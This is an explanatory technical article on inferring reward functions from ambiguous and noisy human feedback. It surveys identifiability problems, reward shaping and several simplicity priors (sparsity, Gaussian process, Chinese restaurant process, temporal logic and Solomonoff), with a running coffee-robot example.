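# Inferring reward functions from ambiguous and noisy human feedback with simplicity priors

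## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from how they behave. The goal is to infer a reward function, which gives each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is. The evidence is feedback, meaning any human behaviour that bears on the reward function, such as a demonstration of the task, a choice between two options, a rating, a correction or a remark. A machine can then use the reward function to look for a good policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

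Human feedback usually fits many reward functions, and some of it is mistaken. One way to handle both problems is to give simpler functions more weight before looking at any feedback. This initial weighting is called a simplicity prior, and there are several competing ways to measure simplicity.

The best-known form of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

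Engineers and economists tried to infer objectives from behaviour before computer scientists did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function by observing optimal control, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observed choices. Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a probability distribution over reward functions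 instead of a single answer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the evidence was people's choices of the better of two segments of behaviour. Developers of language models now use the same method. People compare two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

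### A robot with a cup of coffee

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a room that contains a laptop and a carpet. There are four kinds of route, depending on whether the robot passes over the laptop and whether it crosses the carpet. Only three reward functions are possible. The laptop-only reward subtracts 1 for passing over the laptop, the carpet-only reward subtracts 1 for crossing the carpet, and the "both" reward subtracts 1 for each.

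| Route | Laptop-only | Carpet-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids laptop and carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the laptop, off the carpet | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clear of the laptop, across the carpet | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Over the laptop and across the carpet | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Real experiments look much like this. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) used a seven-joint robot arm that had to learn, among other things, to keep a coffee cup upright and stay clear of the space above a laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated the same type of arm with a coffee cup, and added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors that do not affect the true reward. Their reward function is a weighted sum, $R_w(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists measurable features of the route $\xi$ and $w$ lists how much the person cares about each. The small example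 has two features, each either 0 or 1, and three candidate weights, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$.

### Why not copy the behaviour

A robot that has inferred the laptop-only reward can compute a new path when someone moves the laptop. A robot that only imitates people could, with enough demonstrations, learn which way they steer at each point in the room without representing why, so its copied path may lead straight over the laptop in its new position. More generally, Ramachandran and Amir say that the reward function is usually the shortest, most robust and most transferable description of a task, and that a new policy follows from it whenever the environment changes.

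Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas observed in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a model of past behaviour tends to fail when a government changes policy, which is when the government most wants a forecast. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales hold little information about what a tax cut would do. Economists there estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the market would settle under tax rates nobody had tried. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its researchers inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved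 global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

For language models, the case for a separate reward function is less obvious, because a developer can train the model directly on the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that going through a reward model can only lose information, and proves that under idealised conditions the two procedures end at the same policy. The critical condition is that reward models and policies can represent the same set of functions. In practice, training with a reward model usually works better. The paper tests several explanations for this, partly with experiments on summarising text, and finds most support for the idea that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. The comparisons are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies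 that are optimal for some simple reward model. This is a reason to expect simple rewards to be easier to learn, but it is not evidence that the person's own reward function is simple.

How accurate the inferred reward function must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help the robot behave similarly. They must match if the goal is to learn what the person actually cares about.

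### Bayes' rule for rewards

Start with some probability for each candidate reward function. After the feedback arrives, the new probability of a candidate is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how probable the feedback would be if that candidate were the true one. In symbols, for a reward function $R$ and feedback $D$,

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid R)\, P(R).$$

The term on the left is the posterior, $P(D \mid R)$ is the feedback model, and $P(R)$ is the prior. To make the posterior probabilities sum to 1, we divide the right side by its total over all candidates. This is easy with three candidates but hard with a continuous range of them. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the division by drawing samples from the posterior, which requires only the ratio of one candidate's posterior probability to another's.

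Ramachandran and Amir assume in their feedback model that the person is trying to maximise reward and takes better actions more often, with a formula that sets how much more often. They also assume that the person's policy stays the same over time, so they can treat each observed action as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities.

Now take two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, that give the same probability to every piece of feedback the person could offer. In the ratio of their posteriors the feedback model cancels:

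$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

No amount of data changes this ratio. Only the prior can favour $R_1$ over $R_2$, and it can do so through a preference for simpler reward functions.

Feedback is ambiguous when several reward functions explain it equally well. For example, if a person prefers a route that avoids both a laptop and a carpet to one that crosses both, that preference equally supports a reward function that penalizes only crossing the laptop and one that penalizes only crossing the carpet. Noise is random error, as when the same person, in a hurry, occasionally picks the wrong route. Systematic error runs in a consistent direction, as when someone who minds the carpet but watches only the laptop approves carpet crossings every time.

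More feedback of the same kind reduces the effect of noise, because random errors average out, but it does not resolve ambiguity. When errors are systematic, more feedback can do harm. If the feedback model treats every mistake as random, each approved carpet crossing counts as further evidence that the carpet does not matter, and the posterior becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer.

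Many standard methods treat mistakes as random, including the most popular formulation of the inverse problem, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But Skalse and Abate cite a long record of departures from optimal behaviour that are not random. People discount future rewards more steeply over short delays than over long ones, and they often respond to risk. Most models assume a constant discount rate and neutrality to risk. Merker and colleagues note that a person teaching a robot has limited working memory and attends to some features at the expense of others. The posterior can therefore be reliable about a feature the teacher attended to, such as the laptop, and misleading about those the teacher neglected. The process that turns a reward function into behaviour, called the planner, includes all of these biases,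 and an observer sees only its output.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Suppose that the feedback model is right and the data unlimited. Ambiguity remains even then, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of it each kind of feedback leaves. Their setting is the standard one, a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a course of behaviour is the discounted sum

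$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The simplest example of ambiguity is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns the same return under it, so every policy is optimal and no demonstration can contradict it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

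Hardly any reward function is simpler than the zero function, and every behaviour is optimal under it. A method that picks the simplest reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal will therefore return zero. A feedback model that assigns a probability to the behaviour under each reward function avoids this problem. Under the zero function a person has no reason to favour any route, so steering around the laptop twenty times in a row is very improbable. There is also a degenerate solution among complex functions. Cao and colleagues point out that one can assign any positive reward to whatever the person did in each state, and zero to everything else. This fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates the policy.

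Rescaling the reward creates a milder ambiguity. If the laptop-only reward subtracted 5 instead of 1, every return would be five times as large and their order would stay the same. Adding a constant $k$ to the reward at every step of an endless task also preserves the order, since it raises the return of every policy by $k/(1-\gamma)$. This fails if the task ends on delivery, because a bonus at every step then rewards delay. Noise can help identify the scale. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour reveal at most their order, while comparisons with the right kind of noise reveal how far apart they are in value, because people mix up two options more often when their values are close. The result depends heavily on knowing the exact form of the noise. If the noise level is unknown, a reward function twice as large and a judge who makes more errors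 fit the same data.

Reward shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be higher the closer the robot is to the table where the coffee belongs. With $\gamma$ near 1, the new reward function adds reward for steps towards the table and subtracts reward for steps away from it. Over a whole route, the extra terms cancel because each state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted, at the same discount, when it moves on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and no later action can affect it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling,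 any other change may change the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment.

Shaping allows many reward functions to fit the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the reward function remain undetermined when a demonstrator chooses actions at random but favours the better ones. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ remain free. In a room with 100 positions and 4 possible moves, perfect knowledge of the policy still leaves 100 of the 400 numbers free. Comparisons between whole routes from the same starting point do not detect shaping either, because it adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to both routes' totals. Comparisons between short fragments can detect it, because the fragments start and finish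 in different places.

The remaining source of ambiguity is everything the person never did. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward function only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in states the demonstrator has no chance of visiting. If every coffee demonstration takes place in a room with no carpet, the laptop-only reward and "both" give every route the same value, and the carpet-only reward is zero throughout the room. Gleave and Toyer observe that differences of scale or shaping never change the optimal policy and can be ignored, but many other differences do change it, perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached.

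Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If they all produce the same policy, there is no need to choose among them. Most kinds of feedback pass this test for a robot that stays in the room where it learned, but they can fail it in a new environment, even one where only the odds of each action's results differ. For example, an action might lead to either of two states with equal probability, with one reward function giving +10 and −10 for the two results and another giving 0 for both. The average rewards are equal, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the functions. If the probability of the good result rises to 90%, the averages become 8 and 0. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend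 on the state that follows an action, the data place essentially no constraint on the average reward of any action whose odds have changed.

Varied evidence makes the reward function easier to identify. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the current state and action, watching the same person act in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward function up to an added constant. The coffee robot could start by watching the person in a room with a carpet.

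## Choosing which reward functions count as simple

Varied evidence narrows the set of reward functions that fit, and a simplicity prior favors the simpler ones that remain. This requires a measure of simplicity, and researchers use several. A reward function can count as simple if its numbers are small, it depends on few features, it changes gradually from one situation to the next, a few goals account for it, or a short program computes it. These measures often rank the same two reward functions differently, so choosing a measure means assuming something about what people want.

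### Small numbers

The plainest measure is size. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* combined its search for a sharply separating reward function with a penalty on large rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method. In slightly different notation, it looks for

$$\max_R\ \sum_s \min_{a\neq \pi(s)}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,\pi(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s |R(s)|.$$

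Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the person takes in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $V(s')$ is the discounted reward the person collects from there on. The first sum adds up how much the person would lose in each state by taking the best other action. The second adds up the absolute rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that total. The observed policy must also be optimal under $R$, and no single reward may exceed a fixed bound. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, penalizing absolute rewards pushes most states towards a reward of exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler reward function.

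Doubling every reward doubles both sums, and therefore the score. If some permitted reward function scores above zero, the search can raise its score by scaling up the rewards until one reaches the bound. If none does, the best answer is zero everywhere, the same useless solution that fits any behaviour. Zhu and colleagues derive the value of $\lambda$ at which the answer becomes zero everywhere, and set $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest reward function that is not.

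They tested this on a 16-by-16 grid where every move had a 10 per cent chance of not going as intended. The inferred rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where a random guess would score about 0, and the best policy for the inferred rewards chose the right action in 94 per cent of states. The calculation took 1.65 seconds. The test conditions were favourable, since the method received a complete policy with no errors.

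The penalty suits tasks in which only a few places matter. It works poorly when the things people care about take up a lot of space. Suppose the coffee robot's room has 100 positions, of which the carpet covers 30 and the laptop 2. A reward function that subtracts 1 at each laptop position has a total size of 2, while one that subtracts 1 at each carpet position has a total size of 30. The penalty is fifteen times larger for the carpet reward function only because the carpet covers more positions.

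The method also does badly when people's goals change. Someone who fetches a cup, then coffee, then milk will walk through the same spot in different directions, and no single reward function on positions makes all of those moves optimal. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method will then probably return zero. They propose splitting the record wherever the goal changes and fitting a separate reward function to each piece, though in their example they told the program where to split.

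### What a penalty assumes about people

A penalty looks like a technical convenience, but one can read it as a prior. Ramachandran and Amir consider a Laplacian prior, under which the probability density of a reward $r$ in any state is proportional to $e^{-|r|/2\sigma}$. It peaks sharply at zero, and $\sigma$ sets its width. If the rewards in different states are independent, taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

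$$\log P(R\mid D)=\log P(D\mid R)-\frac{1}{2\sigma}\sum_s |R(s)|+\text{constant}.$$

The middle term is the size penalty, with $1/2\sigma$ in place of $\lambda$. A heavy penalty is therefore equivalent to a strong prior belief that rewards are close to zero.

Their Theorem 2 goes further, stating that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The paper omits the proof. The link between the penalty and the prior is more reliable than the theorem as a whole, because the other terms in the two formulas match less closely. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, so $\log P(D\mid R)$ levels off once the observed actions are clearly the best ones, but Ng and Russell's first sum keeps growing as the rewards grow.

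If we treat the penalty as a prior, we can check whether it describes the task and replace it if it does not. Ramachandran and Amir compare several candidate priors. In the table, $x = r/R_{\max}$ is the reward as a fraction of the maximum possible reward.

| Prior | Density proportional to | What it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a constant, between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | Nothing in particular |
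| Gaussian | $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | Rewards near zero, with large ones very rare |
| Laplacian | $e^{-\lvert r\rvert/2\sigma}$ | Rewards near zero, with an occasional large one |
| Beta | $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ | Rewards near the bottom or the top of the range |
| Ising | $e^{-J\sum R(s)R(s')-H\sum R(s)}$, with the first sum over neighbouring states | Related rewards in neighbouring states |

The uniform prior has no preference for simplicity and suits someone with no prior knowledge of the rewards. The Gaussian and Laplacian priors both suit tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, but the Gaussian penalizes the square of each reward and the Laplacian penalizes its absolute value. A reward of 10 adds 100 to the squared penalty and only 10 to the absolute one, so the Gaussian penalizes a single large goal much more heavily. Reducing a reward from 0.1 to 0 lowers the squared penalty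 by only 0.01 but the absolute penalty by 0.1, which is why the most probable reward function contains exact zeros under the Laplacian and many small nonzero rewards under the Gaussian.

Only the single most probable reward function has those zeros. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average over the posterior, because when the posterior has several separate peaks, the highest one represents the rest poorly. That average seldom has exact zeros, so the choice between reporting it and reporting the most probable reward function depends on whether one wants a representative answer or a sparse one.

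Ramachandran and Amir describe the Beta prior as suited to planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones. But the formula they give is symmetrical, which implies about as many high-reward states as low-reward ones. A version skewed toward low rewards would fit their description better.

The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops the assumption that states are independent. It was tested on adventure games in which a player looks for treasure in a dungeon while avoiding guards and traps. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked. Neighbours tend to have similar rewards because many details stop mattering, as the door does once the player has the treasure. The Ising prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. With the minus sign in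 the formula as printed, the coupling constant $J$ has to be negative, because a positive $J$ would favour opposite rewards for neighbours.

### Few features, or gradual change

A list of rewards for each position is useless in a room with a different layout. A reward function built from features, such as the coffee robot's weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, carries over, and the same penalty can apply to the weights:

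$$P(w)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

For the coffee robot, the absolute weights sum to 1 under the laptop-only and carpet-only rewards and to 2 under "both". If $\lambda$ is set so that each unit of weight halves the probability, the laptop-only and carpet-only rewards get 40 per cent each and "both" gets 20 per cent. The carpet's area no longer affects these probabilities. Under this prior, people are more likely to care about one thing than two, and no one thing is more likely than another. This is sensible when most of the listed features are distractions, like the fork and the marker on the coffee robot's table.

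The choice of units can distort a prior that favours small weights. If one feature is the distance to the laptop, recording it in centimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 100, so the prior barely penalises that weight. Features need a common scale before the sizes of their weights can be compared.

A weighted sum of features also cannot express a preference about combinations of them. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun give the example of a driver who goes as fast as possible except near the police. No pair of weights on speed and police captures this, because whether speed is good depends on whether police are nearby. A designer could make the reward function sparse again by adding a feature for "fast and near police", but would have to know in advance that this combination matters.

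Levine and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the rewards of two states should agree:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (x_i-x_j)^\top\Lambda\,(x_i-x_j)\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the features of the two states, $\beta$ sets how much rewards vary overall, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds a relevance for each feature. Two states that differ only in features of low relevance must have nearly equal rewards. If $K$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of states and $u$ lists their rewards, the log of the prior is, up to a constant,

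$$-\tfrac12\,u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K|.$$

The first term penalises differences in reward between states that are similar under the kernel. The second favours kernels under which rewards vary together, leaving fewer independent quantities to explain. Without further terms, the score rises to infinity as every relevance and every reward falls to zero, so the zero function again scores best. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a term that penalises kernels under which one state's reward fully determines another's. They also add a penalty, $\sum_i\log(\Lambda_{ii}+1)$, that favours few relevant features.

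They tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative within three cells of the first colour but not within two of the second, and zero elsewhere. The other colours did not affect the reward. Given at least 16 example paths of eight steps, the Gaussian process found rewards whose best policy did as well as the true reward's. A linear method improved when its weights had a Laplacian prior, but it could not represent being near both colours. In the driving task with simulated demonstrations and discrete features, the Gaussian process did modestly better than the linear methods on the training highways and far better on new ones. The linear methods had found rewards that worked on the training highways without capturing the true reward.

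Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that with good features a linear method should do about as well as theirs. A smoothness prior also handles abrupt changes poorly. For example, it blurs the jump in reward at the edge of a carpet. They offer a second kernel that stretches the scale around a sharp boundary, but it is harder to fit, and the search has to be restarted from several random points to avoid ending at a poor solution.

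### Few goals

Someone who carries coffee to a table and then returns to the machine is pursuing two simple goals in turn. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How divide the observed actions into groups and give each group a very simple reward function, which is a positive constant at one state, called a subgoal, and zero at all others. An explanation of the behavior then counts as simpler if it has fewer subgoals.

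Their prior over the number of subgoals is the Chinese restaurant process, named after a story about customers choosing tables. The first observed action starts the first subgoal. For the $i$-th action,

$$P(\text{join subgoal } j)=\frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta},\qquad P(\text{start a new subgoal})=\frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of earlier actions that belong to subgoal $j$. Popular subgoals attract more actions, and new ones become rarer as the record grows. With $\eta=1$ the prior expects about 5 subgoals in 100 actions and between 7 and 8 in 1,000. A smaller $\eta$ makes it expect fewer. Nobody has to fix the number in advance, and the data can override the expectation if a demonstration really does have twenty parts.

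This handles round trips, which methods that look for a single reward function cannot handle, but it has three weaknesses. First, to save computation, Michini and How allow only states that the person visited to be subgoals, which assumes that the person reached every subgoal. Second, the method ignores the order of the actions, so it can find that someone wanted the cup and the coffee without finding that the cup came first. Third, a subgoal is always something to reach, so when a person steers around a laptop, the method can describe the detour only as a series of waypoints, which will be wrong after someone moves the laptop. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fixes part of this by giving each subtask its own constraints as well as a goal, and infers both from a single demonstration. A constraint might be an alignment that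 an arm must keep for part of the movement.

### Short formulas and programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, cite the example of Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of one supermarket's car park. This goal is complicated by most of the measures discussed so far, because it needs a reward at every space, one subgoal per space, and a memory of which spaces he has used. But it can be written as a short program, a loop that adds a point for each new space.

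Description length captures this kind of simplicity. Fix a language for writing reward functions, let $L(R)$ be the number of bits that $R$ takes in it, and set

$$P(R)\;\propto\;2^{-L(R)}.$$

Each extra bit halves the prior probability. For two reward functions,

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=2^{\,L(R_2)-L(R_1)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R_1)}{P(D\mid R_2)},$$

so a function that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less probable and has to earn that back from the feedback. If the shorter function treats every comparison as a coin toss and the longer one predicts every answer with certainty, each answer doubles the odds, and ten answers restore the balance. Real answers contain errors, so in practice it takes more.

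The measure suits goals with structure, such as repetition, conditions and order, which formal logic can express compactly. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues) describes tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Its formulas combine conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be done, and pairs of subtasks that must come in a certain order. A formula might require the coffee robot to always stay off the laptop, eventually deliver the cup, and not pour before the cup is in place. A formula becomes a reward function if every history that satisfies it scores 1 and every other history scores 0.

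Their method found formulas with over 90 per cent similarity to the true ones, both in a simulated navigation task and in setting a real dinner table. Similarity is the share of all clauses in either formula that appear in both. The prior favours longer formulas, although the result is sometimes taken as a success for simplicity. It includes each candidate "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. The feedback model also favours longer formulas, because each extra clause doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. This is reasonable because people who keep satisfying a demanding formula probably mean to, whereas an empty formula permits everything and so fits every demonstration, just as the zero reward does.

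The model can mistake coincidences for rules. If someone happens to put down the fork before the knife in every demonstration, that order may seem required. More varied demonstrations correct this, because Shah and colleagues made one demonstration that breaks a rule cancel the support of four that follow it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) extended the model to also learn from examples of the task done wrongly. The designers still have to supply the candidate clauses and a way to detect whether each one holds.

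Programs can express more than these formulas, and Davidson and colleagues studied which programs correspond to people's goals. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule, and translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a small programming language. The games contained 126 distinct structures, such as "the agent holds a ball". The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. A language with short names for the common structures will describe most of these goals briefly.

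Program length also does not explain why people in the same data invented games about stacking blocks and games about throwing balls, but none about stacking balls. "Stack three balls" is as short a program as "stack three blocks". Davidson and colleagues therefore scored each program on 89 features, including its size, whether its parts fit together and whether its demands are physically feasible. They trained the score by contrasting the real games with randomly damaged copies, then searched for new programs with high scores. Drawing programs from the grammar alone worked much worse. That method is close to a pure length prior, because each extra choice lowers a program's probability.

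A hundred other people rated real and generated games on five-point scales, without knowing which were which, and gave 892 sets of ratings. Generated games of the same broad type as a participant's game scored 0.20 points below the real games for human-likeness, with a standard error of 0.27, which is no clear difference. Generated games of a type that no participant had invented scored 1.40 points below the real ones, with a standard error of 0.28, and were also about a point less fun to play. The trained score had rated many of these games highly. It reflected what makes a program well formed better than what people want in unfamiliar kinds of games, and unfamiliar cases are where an inferred reward function most needs a good prior.

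The score also favoured typical games, and raters found higher-scoring games less creative. Used as a prior, it would give a lower probability to unusual goals like Gareth Wild's. Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals from behaviour, but so far they have only generated goals. They also doubt that every goal has an obvious program, and give "I want to do well in school" as a hard case.

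### Every computable reward function

A language for bedroom games cannot describe a preference about carpets. The most general prior of this kind admits every reward function that any program can compute. It comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the formula for strings of bits. Carried over to reward functions, it is

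$$P_U(R)\;\propto\;\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=R}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $p$ is a program that makes it compute $R$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The shortest program contributes the most, and its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $R$. Having many programs also helps, so a function that one can compute in several short ways gets extra weight.

The attraction is that nobody has to guess in advance what people might care about. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, starts from the view that human values are far too complex to write down by hand, and proposes a general framework for estimating them from behaviour. A simplicity prior allows for complex values but requires more evidence for them, in proportion to their complexity. If a faithful description of someone's values is a million bits longer than a crude one, the feedback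 has to supply about a million bits of evidence in its favour, and a person answering yes-or-no questions supplies at most one bit per answer.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies the idea more widely still. He asks what utility function any given structure has in a world made only of cells that change by fixed rules, with no agents marked out in advance. A utility function $u$ scores entire histories of the world. He applies Bayes' rule with the structure itself as the evidence, so the feedback model is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise $u$ would have put that structure there. Effects that almost any structure would produce therefore reveal little about its utility function. For example, nearly every structure increases entropy, so an agent who wanted more entropy would have had no special reason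 to choose this one, and its presence is weak evidence for a utility function that values entropy. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior, which gives less weight to utility functions that take more symbols to describe and none to those that no program can compute.

For any structure, there is a utility function that gives the top score to exactly what the structure does, like the reward function that rewards people for whatever they did. The prior penalises such functions because they usually have to contain a description of the behaviour, which makes them long. The penalty is smaller when the behaviour itself has a short description.

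No computer can evaluate this prior. Finding the shortest program for $R$ requires knowing whether any shorter program that is still running will ever produce $R$, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. A practical version stops the search after a fixed time and uses the shortest program it has found.

### The same preferences in different forms

All of these measures score a reward function as written, and different reward functions can express the same preferences. Suppose that in an endless task, a person always walks to the table and stays there. One reward function gives 1 at the table and 0 at the other 99 positions. Another gives 0 at the table and −1 everywhere else. They differ by a constant, so only the prior can separate them. The size penalty is 1 for the first and 99 for the second, but the two are about equally short as programs.

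This is harmless as long as the task never ends, but not if the robot can end it by leaving through a door. Under the first reward function, leaving early means giving up the reward at the table. Under the second, each step spent away from the table carries a penalty, so the robot does best to leave if the door is closer than the table. A preference for small numbers therefore determines whether the robot leaves, even though no evidence bears on that choice.

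Reward shaping causes the same trouble. Adding a potential lengthens the program by the number of bits needed to write the potential, so the prior strongly favors the unshaped reward over one with an elaborate potential, but only slightly over one with a very short potential. Scale also matters when adding up the welfare of several individuals, because, as Oesterheld notes, $2u$ counts for twice as much as $u$. His formula defines an individual's welfare as an average over utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so how the prior divides its weight between $u$ and $2u$ affects how much that individual matters. He sets this problem aside.

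One remedy is to put every reward function into a standard form before measuring its complexity, for instance by rescaling it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Both versions of the table reward then become the same function. Another is to give each set of equivalent reward functions a single prior weight, based on its shortest member. Either way, someone has to decide which functions count as equivalent, and that depends on where the robot will go next, because the two table rewards stop being equivalent once there is a door.

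### Short in which language?

A reward function's description length also depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are two languages for the coffee robot. Language A has separate words for the laptop and the carpet, so penalising both takes two words and a connective. Language B has one word for "things that spills ruin", which covers both, so penalising only one takes extra symbols. The lengths in this table are invented, but the probabilities follow from them.

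| Reward function | Bits in A | Prior in A | Bits in B | Prior in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-only | 3 | 44% | 4 | 17% |
| Carpet-only | 3 | 44% | 4 | 17% |
| Both | 5 | 11% | 2 | 67% |

Suppose the person demonstrates the task many times in rooms without a carpet and always steers around the laptop. This nearly rules out the carpet-only reward but doesn't change the relative probability of the other two. A robot using language A ends up 80 per cent sure that the carpet does not matter, while a robot using language B ends up 80 per cent sure that it does. If crossing the carpet saves effort worth half a point, the first robot crosses it and the second goes around.

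A result called the invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. For any two universal languages there is a constant $c$ such that, for every reward function,

$$|K_A(R)-K_B(R)|\le c,$$

where $K_A(R)$ and $K_B(R)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for $R$ in each. The reason is that one can always write an interpreter for B in A, put it in front of any program in B, and run the result. The constant is at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed, one in each direction. That is reassuring for objects with enormous descriptions and not for small ones. An interpreter of one kilobyte is 8,000 bits long, so the theorem allows two languages to disagree about the relative probability of two reward functions by a factor of $2^{8000}$ or more. The coffee robot's reward functions take a handful of bits.

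Defenders of universal priors reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. The theorem behind this reply, which Neth sets out, covers only predictions of future observations, so the reply is weaker for reward inference. Any two Solomonoff priors give positive probability to every finite sequence of observations, and neither probability is ever lower than the other by more than a fixed factor, so the priors' predictions almost surely converge. The robots using A and B agree perfectly about what the person will do in rooms without a carpet, but they still disagree about the reward function behind it.

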